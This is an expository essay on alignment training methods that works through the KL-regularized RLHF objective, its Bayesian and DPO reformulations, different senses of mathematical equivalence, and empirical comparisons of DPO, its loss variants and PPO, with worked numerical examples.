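# How mathematically equivalent formulations of alignment methods steer researchers toward different practices

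## The objective that the rival formulations share

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and avoid responses that people dislike. For much of this tuning, they rely on one formula, which adds up the scores of the model's responses and subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

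Researchers have read that formula in three ways. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats it as reinforcement learning, in which training makes the model's high-scoring responses more likely. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the starting model is better understood as a prior and the scores as evidence, so that tuning approximates an updated belief about what text to produce. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) rearranges it into a classification problem, in which the model learns to separate the better of two responses from the worse.

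These groups then built different methods. Ziegler and colleagues trained a separate scoring network and ran a reinforcement learning algorithm against it. Rafailov and colleagues' method, DPO, uses neither and instead fits the model to human comparisons in one supervised step. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) lists contributions that include work on distribution matching, in which researchers first specify the distribution of text they want and then train a model toward it.

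Some of the difference in practice between mathematically equivalent formulations surely has ordinary causes, since a supervised step takes less compute than a reinforcement learning loop. Some of it may be mathematical, because several of the supposed equivalences hold only under assumptions that real training breaks. Any effect of the formulation on what people thought to try is the difference that remains after accounting for these two causes, and looking for it requires the shared formula in full.

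### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy in this sense, as *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) notes, because it assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. Each response it writes is one draw from those probabilities. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Real models choose among far too many responses to list, but the arithmetic is the same.

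The scores come from people, and people are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that their labelers could not give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful. The usual unit of data is therefore a preference pair: a prompt, a response that someone preferred and a response that they rejected. To turn such pairs into scores, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

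P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, a person prefers C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting the chance of a win from the gap in points. Adding ten to all three rewards would leave every prediction unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

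The Bradley–Terry model can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe that human values are a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a tractable likelihood for comparisons and a local approximation to a more complicated process.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. One network learned a reward from their choices while another, the policy, learned to maximize that reward. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The fitted model allowed a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The work did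 not involve a language model, and the objective did not keep the policy close to a starting point.

The starting policy matters much more for language models than in classical reinforcement learning. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classical methods begin with a random policy, whereas a pretrained model already has abilities that careless optimization can ruin. When Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they added a penalty for drifting from the reference model to keep the outputs varied and to hold the policy in the region where the learned reward was still valid. In tasks where labelers judged only the style of a continuation, they also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since nothing else would. People preferred the continuations of a model tuned with 5,000 comparisons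 to those of the original model 86% of the time.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the procedure that most people now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each. The researchers used every pair within a ranking to train an explicit reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and response and outputs one number. Finally, they trained the policy, the language model itself, to score well on the reward model across 31,000 prompts. This step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a penalty for departing from the model produced in the first step. Labelers preferred the outputs of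 the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

### KL divergence in both directions

The penalty in these systems is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), with the sum running over all responses y.

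The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under P than under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change the result, so it is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one.

This gives two quantities for a policy π and a reference model π_ref. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the policy's own samples. It grows large when the policy often gives a response that the reference model hardly ever gives, but it penalizes fairly lightly the loss of responses that the policy has dropped. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's samples and penalizes dropped responses heavily. If the policy always answers C, which the reference model gives 20% of the time, reverse KL is log(1/0.2), about 1.61, while forward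 KL is infinite because the policy never gives A or B, which the reference model gives the other 80% of the time.

Reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering. RLHF uses reverse KL at least partly for convenience, since training already draws samples from the policy, and the difference between the log probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to those samples estimates the divergence. Reverse KL can also perform better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that it did so in a test on mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than the task needed.

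### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

Put together, the reward and the penalty make up the KL-regularized objective. For one prompt it is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Training averages J over many prompts and looks for the policy that makes it largest. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the answer has a closed form:

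π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The target distribution π* gives each response a probability equal to its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z. Z is the sum of those products over all responses, so the new probabilities add up to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short proof by Lagrange multipliers that π* is the only maximum of J. The idea is that at the best policy, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be equal for every response, because otherwise moving a little probability from a response where it is low to one where it is high would raise J.

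For A, B and C at β = 1, the products are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and Z is 2.79. Dividing each product by Z gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The table compares this policy with three others.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
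| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1 the optimum has an objective value of 1.03. Leaving the model unchanged gives 0.70, and always answering C gives only 0.39, even though C is the best response. B's probability barely changes, although its reward is higher than the reference model's average, because its gain relative to A and its loss relative to C nearly cancel.

β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. As it grows, the optimum approaches the reference model, and as it shrinks toward zero, all the probability ends up on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse has nothing to do with a faulty reward. Even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, an objective without the penalty would still have a single repeated response as its best policy (or a handful, in case of a tie). In practice the scores are faulty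 too, and a small β gives the policy more room to find responses that the reward model overrates.

The closed form also implies that responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, and that a response the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1 to keep its scale consistent across training. They found that runs with the same β could still end at quite different KL divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the task of writing cheerful continuations.

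Only the reverse KL penalty gives the exponential form. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under a forward KL penalty as β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example with β = 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.12, 0.13 and 0.75, and A has three times the probability it has under the reverse penalty. The phrase "a KL penalty" therefore doesn't specify the optimal policy unless the direction is also given.

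### The formula in practice

Actual training matches this objective only loosely. The objective for the main InstructGPT models had a third term, which rewarded the policy for continuing to predict pretraining text well, because Ouyang and colleagues had seen scores on public language benchmarks fall without it. Fan notes that PPO and its relatives optimize surrogates that approximate the objective. A network with a fixed architecture may also be unable to represent π* exactly.

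The formula is nonetheless still used, including outside the setting it came from. Lambert describes a KL penalty against a reference model as part of most RLHF implementations in 2026. The same objective also appears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, rather than a model of human preference. Researchers agree less about the penalty in that setting. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods of this kind omit it so that the policy can move further from the reference model, while other researchers find that a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability.

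Ziegler and colleagues published the closed form in 2019, three years before Korbak and colleagues made it the center of their argument and four before Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward to obtain DPO. Ziegler's team used it to check how close PPO came to the optimum. In a test where they knew the true reward, they drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the best reward that any policy could reach at a given divergence. PPO fell well short of that estimate after two million training continuations and came close with more. At larger divergences they could not draw enough samples to make the estimate, so they had only PPO's own results.

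## What it means for two formulations to be equivalent

Researchers who call two training methods equivalent may mean that the methods score every policy alike, or only that they have the same best policy. They may also mean that both methods update the model in the same direction at each step, or that every reward in one corresponds to a policy in the other. These relations differ in strength. The mathematics might explain why researchers using two formulations adopted different practices if the formulations share only a best policy, but not if they score every policy alike.

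### Same objective and same optimum

Two formulations have the same objective if their values differ only by a constant and a positive or negative factor, for every policy. (A negative factor turns maximizing into minimizing.) The KL-regularized objective has a partner of this kind. Solving the formula for the target distribution for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J makes the reference model cancel:

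J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

Since neither β nor Z depends on the policy, maximizing reward minus penalty is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target distribution. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy is the same under both formulations even when it must come from a limited family, such as the distributions one network can represent.

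Two formulations have the same optimum if the same policy is best under both, however they score the others. For example, the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π\*), and the forward KL divergence, KL(π\*‖π), both reach zero only when the policy equals the target. The table shows scores for four policies in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, at β = 1.

| Policy (A, B, C) | J | Reverse KL to target | Forward KL to target |
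|---|---|---|---|
| Target (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Never A (0, 0.30, 0.70) | 0.82 | 0.20 | infinite |
| Reference model (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 0.39 | 0.64 | infinite |

J and the reverse KL add up to log Z, about 1.03, in every row apart from rounding, so they rank the policies in the same order. Forward KL puts the same policy first but a different one second. The policy that never answers A scores better than the reference model on J, but its forward KL is infinite because the target answers A 18% of the time.

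This disagreement matters when the optimum is unattainable. A developer who could choose only between the reference model and the policy that never answers A would pick differently under the two objectives, although both have the same optimum in principle. Real networks can also represent only a limited set of policies. A claim that two methods share an optimum therefore usually depends on realizability, the assumption that the model family being trained contains the exact solution, and often on further assumptions about data and optimization.

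### Same expected gradient

Training adjusts a policy in small steps rather than comparing whole policies. Each step uses a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves the objective fastest. Training usually estimates this gradient from a few samples. Two procedures with different losses can still have the same gradient on average.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a variant of SPIN, a self-play method, has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with no assumption about the model family. Both methods start from demonstrations, which are examples of good responses. SFT simply raises the probability of these demonstrations. SPIN pairs each one, as the preferred response, with a fresh sample from the current policy as the rejected response. In the variant, the loss is linear in the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards.

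The three-response example can be used to check this result. Suppose the policy still matches the reference model, the demonstration is C, and the network computes its probabilities from one raw score per response. An SFT step moves the scores of A, B and C in the direction (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8). A linear SPIN step raises the score of C by one unit and lowers the score of the response the policy sampled by one unit. The direction is (−1, 0, +1) if the policy sampled A and (0, −1, +1) if it sampled B, and a sample of C produces no change. Weighting these by the policy's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8), the same direction as the SFT step. Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples has no effect on average because the probabilities must still add up to one. Swamy and colleagues liken it to reinforcement learning in which every response earns a reward of 1, which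 leaves the policy unchanged on average.

In the linear case, the opponent in self-play contributes nothing to the update on average, but sampling from it takes compute and adds noise to each step. This result doesn't extend to the sigmoid loss that DPO uses, which weights pairs unequally, so the opponent's contributions don't cancel. Even in the linear case, the two losses have different values, because the SPIN loss includes the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. That term drops out of the update only because training treats the samples as fixed. Conversely, estimates of the KL penalty can have equal values but different gradients.

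### One-to-one correspondence

Rewards and policies also correspond one to one if we treat rewards that differ only by a constant as the same. For the target in the table, the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability to its reference probability is −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. These values are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z. Subtracting the same constant from every reward does not change comparisons between responses, so the policy retains everything about the reward that could be learned from preference data.

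The correspondence guarantees that every reward has a matching policy, but fitting a reward and fitting a policy to the same data need not produce a matching pair. De Haro (2019) argues in *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* that two physical theories with matching structures are equivalent only if the matched parts also refer to the same things in the world. He warns that errors in the formalism are usually easy to spot, while oversights of interpretation "often remain hidden in the background". Any policy has an implicit reward in the algebraic sense, but the name can mislead, because whether that number measures what people prefer depends on how the policy was trained.

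### Which comparisons isolate the formulation

The Bayesian reading of RLHF has the same objective as the reinforcement learning reading. It treats the target distribution as a posterior, and by the identity above, minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the policy to that posterior is equivalent to maximizing J. Researchers using either reading therefore rank policies the same way and, for the exact objective, get the same gradient up to a constant factor. Since the two problems are the same, if these researchers design different experiments, the cause must lie elsewhere. It may be the formulation, or it may be their education, budget or software.

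DPO and RLHF share only an optimum, and only under conditions that include realizability and matching families of rewards and policies. Away from that optimum, they score policies differently, since DPO evaluates them on a fixed set of response pairs and the RLHF objective J evaluates them on their own samples. When people who use DPO get different results or develop different habits from people who use RLHF, they may be responding correctly to this mathematical difference. A study of framing that relied on this comparison alone could not determine whether the framing or the mathematics was responsible.

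Physics has older versions of this problem. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange reformulated Newton's mechanics using a single energy-related function of a system's possible configurations instead of the forces on each body. The two approaches yield the same motions in standard cases. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, explains that whether Lagrange proposed a new theory depends on what one takes the content of a theory to be. Philosophers usually require equivalent theories to agree on all measurable predictions, and some have considered that agreement sufficient. Judging whether two training methods are equivalent likewise requires deciding whether a method's content is the best policy, the ranking of all policies or the path that training takes. Weatherall is more definite that Lagrange's methods let people solve more problems, or at least solve some of them more easily.

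### How equivalent formulations lead to different work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. For example, a geometry problem might state that a line crosses two parallel lines without mentioning the eight angles that result. Anyone who draws the lines can see which angles are alternate interior angles, but a reader with only the sentence must work it out. Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, traces the distinction to a debate among psychologists in the 1970s about whether the mind holds image-like representations.

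How easy a formulation is to use also depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon point out that physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from diagrams will find them largely useless. By the same reasoning, writing RLHF as Bayesian inference should mainly help people who already know how to approximate posteriors.

People and computers can find different versions of the same problem easier. In *The Power of Representation*, Norman describes a game in which two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If one player has 8, 4 and 5 and the other has 2 and 3, the second player must take 6 to block, but most people need some arithmetic to see it. Arranging the digits in a 3×3 magic square turns the game into tic-tac-toe and makes the threat obvious at a glance. The arithmetic version is easier for a computer, because a program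 that played spatially would have to calculate whether marks lie on a straight line.

Equivalent formulations most plainly lead to different work when one takes less effort or compute, as DPO does with its single supervised step. De Haro and Cinti (2026), in *Dualities in Physics*, describe pairs of equivalent physical theories in which calculations that are hard in one are easy in the other. People choose the easier calculation to save effort, so their choice is not evidence that the formulation changed what they could imagine.

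Equivalent forms can also make a learning algorithm generalize differently. Rewriting a reward as a policy leaves the set of possible solutions unchanged, but it may change which solution a network finds from limited data. Swamy and colleagues trained explicit reward models and policies from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons, and the reward models predicted held-out preferences better than the policies did. This effect comes from how networks learn, so it would remain even if every researcher were fluent in both formulations.

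A formulation can influence researchers through what it displays. RLHF produces a reward for each response, which researchers can plot during training or check against their own judgment. With DPO, they see the reward only if they think to compute it from two probabilities. Norman observes that people tend to forget whatever a representation leaves out, or give it little weight.

In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) tested whether visible constraints change how people solve a problem. They gave 18 undergraduates, in random order, three versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving three objects of different sizes between three places. The rules were always the same: move one object at a time, take only the largest object in a place, and put it only where it will be the largest. With oranges on plates, the students had to memorize all three rules.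 With donuts on poles, they could take only the top donut, so the stack enforced one rule. Stacked cups full of coffee enforced two, because the students also knew that putting a smaller cup on a larger one would spill the coffee.

The more rules the objects enforced, the faster the students finished and the fewer moves and errors they made, although the difference between donuts and coffee was not statistically significant. Every error broke a rule that the student had to remember. The strategies are more relevant here. Moving the smallest object to its destination first reduces the puzzle to one with two objects. Students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games, but in only 11 of the orange games and 10 of the donut games. Zhang and Norman suggest that the danger of spilling prompted them to deal with the smallest cup first.

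That is direct evidence that the form of a problem can change the plan people find for it, though 18 games per version is a small sample for comparing strategies. An effect that appears in a few minutes with a puzzle could vanish among researchers, who have months to think and colleagues who may know the other formulation. It could also grow if a whole field learns the same formulation from the same papers.

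The closest evidence about research is testimony. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that Hans Bethe was working on a problem in quantum electrodynamics, where a correction to the electron's mass came out infinite. Bethe wanted to change the theory at high frequencies to make the correction finite, preferably in a way consistent with relativity. Feynman had spent years on an unusual formulation that made consistency with relativity immediately visible, and he offered to bring Bethe a suitable change the next day. He had never used the formulation to solve a relativistic problem, and a first attempt at the blackboard went wrong, but the change worked when he redid the calculation.

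Feynman concluded that theories with identical predictions are "not psychologically identical" to someone looking for a new theory, because each suggests different modifications. He wanted physicists as a group to keep many formulations in use, in case the truth lay in an unfashionable direction. The two ways of writing J also suggest different modifications. A researcher who sees a reward minus a penalty might adjust β or redesign the reward, while one who sees a divergence from a target might reverse the divergence or choose another target. Reversing the divergence gives a different objective, so rewriting J in an equivalent form can lead researchers to a method that is not equivalent.

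### The objection that framing is mere psychology

A skeptic could accept all of this and still deny that it matters. If two formulations have the same content, they differ only in how readers think about them, and a skilled enough reader would translate one into the other without losing anything. Some philosophers of science have taken a similar view of understanding in general, regarding it as a "psychological afterglow" that adds nothing important to the explanation that produced it.

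Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, replies that some reformulations change what a person needs to know to reach the answer, and that this does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Hamiltonian mechanics describes a system by its positions and momenta, whereas Lagrange's version uses positions and velocities. If the system has a suitable symmetry, one momentum is constant, and a physicist using the Hamiltonian version can drop a degree of freedom from the problem. In Lagrange's version, the matching velocity may still vary and must stay in the calculation. Hunt contrasts this with trivial changes of notation, such as writing V for 5 throughout an argument, which don't change what the reader needs to know.

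DPO passes Hunt's test easily. Z has too many terms to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one implicit reward from the other. Anyone using DPO can therefore ignore Z, whether or not they understand why it cancels.

Hunt's reply establishes that formulations differ in a way that can matter, but not that a particular researcher found a particular method because of one. Hunt's *Symmetry and Reformulation* itself discusses problems in quantum chemistry that chemists can solve either with the mathematics of symmetry groups or with elementary methods that are more tedious but require less mathematics, so the answers were available without the reformulation. An effect described as psychological can still help explain why people chose one line of research over another, but showing that it did requires evidence about those people.

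### A test of influence

Three questions help to judge whether a formulation influenced a piece of work.

1. **Do the authors say that the formulation gave them the idea?** A statement to that effect is useful but not decisive, since authors write introductions after the work is done and may present a tidier path than the one they took. Silence is weak evidence the other way.
2. **Could someone have stated the method in the other formulation, or did it already exist there?** Among exact equivalents a translation nearly always exists, so what counts is how natural it would have been and whether anyone made it. If the method already existed in the other formulation, the new one was not necessary for inventing it, though it may have helped the method spread.
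3. **Would cost, data or available software explain the change as well?** If so, the case for influence remains unproven, even if the authors credit the formulation.

Feynman's account is mixed. He credits his formulation with suggesting modifications, which is evidence that it influenced his ideas. But he also says that it was not strictly necessary, and that one of his best-known ideas, treating a positron as an electron moving backward in time, is exactly equivalent to an older picture. His methods also saved a great deal of labor. He once spent an evening on a calculation that included, as a special case, a result that had taken another physicist, Slotnick, six months. People urged him to publish because the methods looked like an easy way to calculate, so the labor saved could by itself explain their interest.

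## Direct preference optimization and how it changed practice

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the policy that maximizes it. Rafailov and colleagues considered reinforcement learning complex and often unstable for language models, so they instead wrote the reward in terms of its optimal policy. This let them train the policy directly on human comparisons.

### From a reward to a loss

The derivation begins with the logarithm of the target distribution:

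log π\*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The example with responses A, B and C confirms the inversion. At β = 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, compared with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the reference model, so the first term of the formula is −1.31 for A, −0.31 for B and 0.69 for C. Adding β log Z, which is 1.31, to each of these gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

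With a real model, nobody can do that last addition. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them and every other length. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, in which β log Z cancels. If y_w is the response that a person preferred and y_l is the one they rejected,

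P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π\*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π\*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

For C against A the difference is 0.69 + 1.31 = 2, which gives 88%, the same as the original rewards.

The policy π\* is still unknown. The last step puts the policy being trained, π, in its place and adjusts π until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Writing r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the implicit reward, the loss for one pair is

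L = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)),

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. RLHF uses the same loss to fit an explicit reward model, with the network's output in place of r̂. So DPO still involves fitting a reward, but the language model itself plays the part of the reward model, and the best policy for the fitted reward is the one the developer already has. This matches the result of RLHF only under assumptions that real datasets and networks often break.

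### What one training step does

Each step moves the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

−∇L = β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)].

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The sigmoid in front of it weights each pair between 0 and 1. The weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half.

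The weights also determine where training stops. At the target in the example, a label favoring C over A has a weight of 0.12, and a label favoring A over C has a weight of 0.88. People choose C 88% of the time, so the many small pushes toward C exactly balance the few large pushes toward A. If every label favored C, there would be no pushes toward A, and the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grew.

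Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. This is called likelihood displacement.

### What leaves the pipeline

A typical PPO setup uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network, which makes the updates less noisy by predicting how much reward a response will earn. The policy must also generate new responses throughout training, which is slow. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it generates no text during training. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset in advance. Lambert estimates in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory use. The core of the DPO loss takes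 four lines of code.

The reward model had other uses, though. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used reward models with 70 billion parameters to score a smaller policy's answers to grade-school math problems that had no preference labels. The policy's accuracy on a test of similar problems rose from 46% to as much as 62%. They also had several reward models pick the best of 16 responses from an unchanged policy, which allowed them to compare the scorers without training a policy. Plain DPO can't learn from a prompt without a labeled pair, and it has no separate scorer that a developer could replace while keeping the rest of the method fixed.

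In principle the implicit reward could do some of these jobs, since it assigns a score to any response. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could usefully label its own responses to new prompts. Their original code computes the implicit rewards of both responses alongside the loss, so anyone who runs it can follow them during training. That weakens any claim that DPO users never saw a reward, although the code scores only responses already in the dataset.

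### From failed replications to Zephyr

Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF when DPO appeared in May 2023. Most open models that their developers called aligned had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues ran into the problem when they tested a public model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. They could not find a prompt or sampling setting with which it beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters.

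The original DPO experiments used models with up to six billion parameters. In one, the policy completed movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Because that PPO run used the true reward, its lower score probably reflects poor optimization rather than a flaw in using an explicit reward. In a second experiment, the models summarized Reddit posts. In GPT-4's evaluations, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO 58% of the time.

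DPO took several months to catch on. Lambert says that people needed until about the fall of 2023 to find suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. The Zephyr model convinced many of them. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built it from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written responses that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, they used the top-rated response as the preferred one and randomly chose one of the other three as the rejected one.

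Training Zephyr required no human annotators, and a run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and was tuned with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models in math and coding, and Tunstall and colleagues did not consider safety. When they applied DPO to the base model without the initial supervised stage, the model learned nothing useful from the preferences.

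Tülu 2, a family of Llama 2 models with public weights and data, followed that autumn. Ivison and colleagues report that the largest, tuned with DPO, reached state-of-the-art results on two chat leaderboards. Lambert, who worked on Zephyr and both Tülu projects discussed here, credits these models with opening up research on post-training. Meta then used DPO or a variant of it for Llama 3 Instruct, and NVIDIA did so for Nemotron 4 340B.

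### Editing the loss

Once preference training was a short loss function, researchers began to modify it. Lambert describes many of the variants as one-line edits and recalls that working on them in 2024 was as exciting as reinforcement learning was in 2025. In the table, h(y) stands for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

| Method | Loss for one pair, or change from DPO | Uses a reference model |
|---|---|---|
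| DPO | −log σ(β h(y_w) − β h(y_l)) | Yes |
| IPO | (h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2β))² | Yes |
| KTO | Learns from single responses marked good or bad, without pairs | Yes |
| ORPO | −log π(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)) | No |
| SimPO | −log σ(β × mean log probability of y_w − β × mean log probability of y_l − γ) | No |

IPO (identity preference optimization) gives training a finite target even when every annotator prefers the same response, because its squared loss is smallest when the gap between the two log ratios is exactly 1/(2β). KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) makes data easier to collect because each label can be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response.

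ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) and SimPO (simple preference optimization) depart further from the derivation. ORPO defines the odds of a response as π(y)/(1 − π(y)). The first term of its loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because the method was meant to replace two training stages with one. SimPO averages the log probability over the tokens of a response, which removes the advantage of short responses, and requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a margin γ.

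Neither SimPO nor ORPO includes π_ref, the term that tied DPO to the KL-regularized objective. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference model, which gives every response the same probability. But a KL penalty against a uniform distribution only rewards variety and doesn't keep the policy near what the model learned in pretraining. Averaging over tokens also breaks the link to the objective, because an averaged log-probability is no longer the logarithm of a proper probability. ORPO's odds ratio doesn't come from a reinforcement learning objective the way DPO's log ratio does. Both methods kept DPO's practice of fitting a policy to fixed pairs with a classification loss, but not the argument that had justified it.

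### Comparisons with PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, while DPO often produced the best results on academic benchmarks. They investigated whether researchers had been running PPO badly. On APPS, a set of programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts before any reinforcement learning. PPO with a batch size of 64 reduced this to 18.0%, which on its own would have suggested that the method was harmful. After they normalized the training signal, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy, PPO reached 44.4%.

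Tuned this way, PPO beat DPO on every task the researchers tried. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 rated PPO's response higher in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On a safety dataset, 99.5% of PPO's responses were safe. For DPO the figure was 55.4%, which rose to 95.8% after the researchers filtered its data and gave it a better starting model.

The widest gap was on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. The score is the share of problems solved when the model writes 1,000 programs per problem and submits ten. The supervised model scored 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. DPO scored zero and often produced meaningless fragments of code. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because PPO trained on the model's own programs, scored by tests, while DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. Xu and colleagues also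 tried an iterative version of DPO on APPS, using tests to label the model's own programs. The 34-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, still fewer than the supervised model, so the source of the data can't fully explain DPO's poor results.

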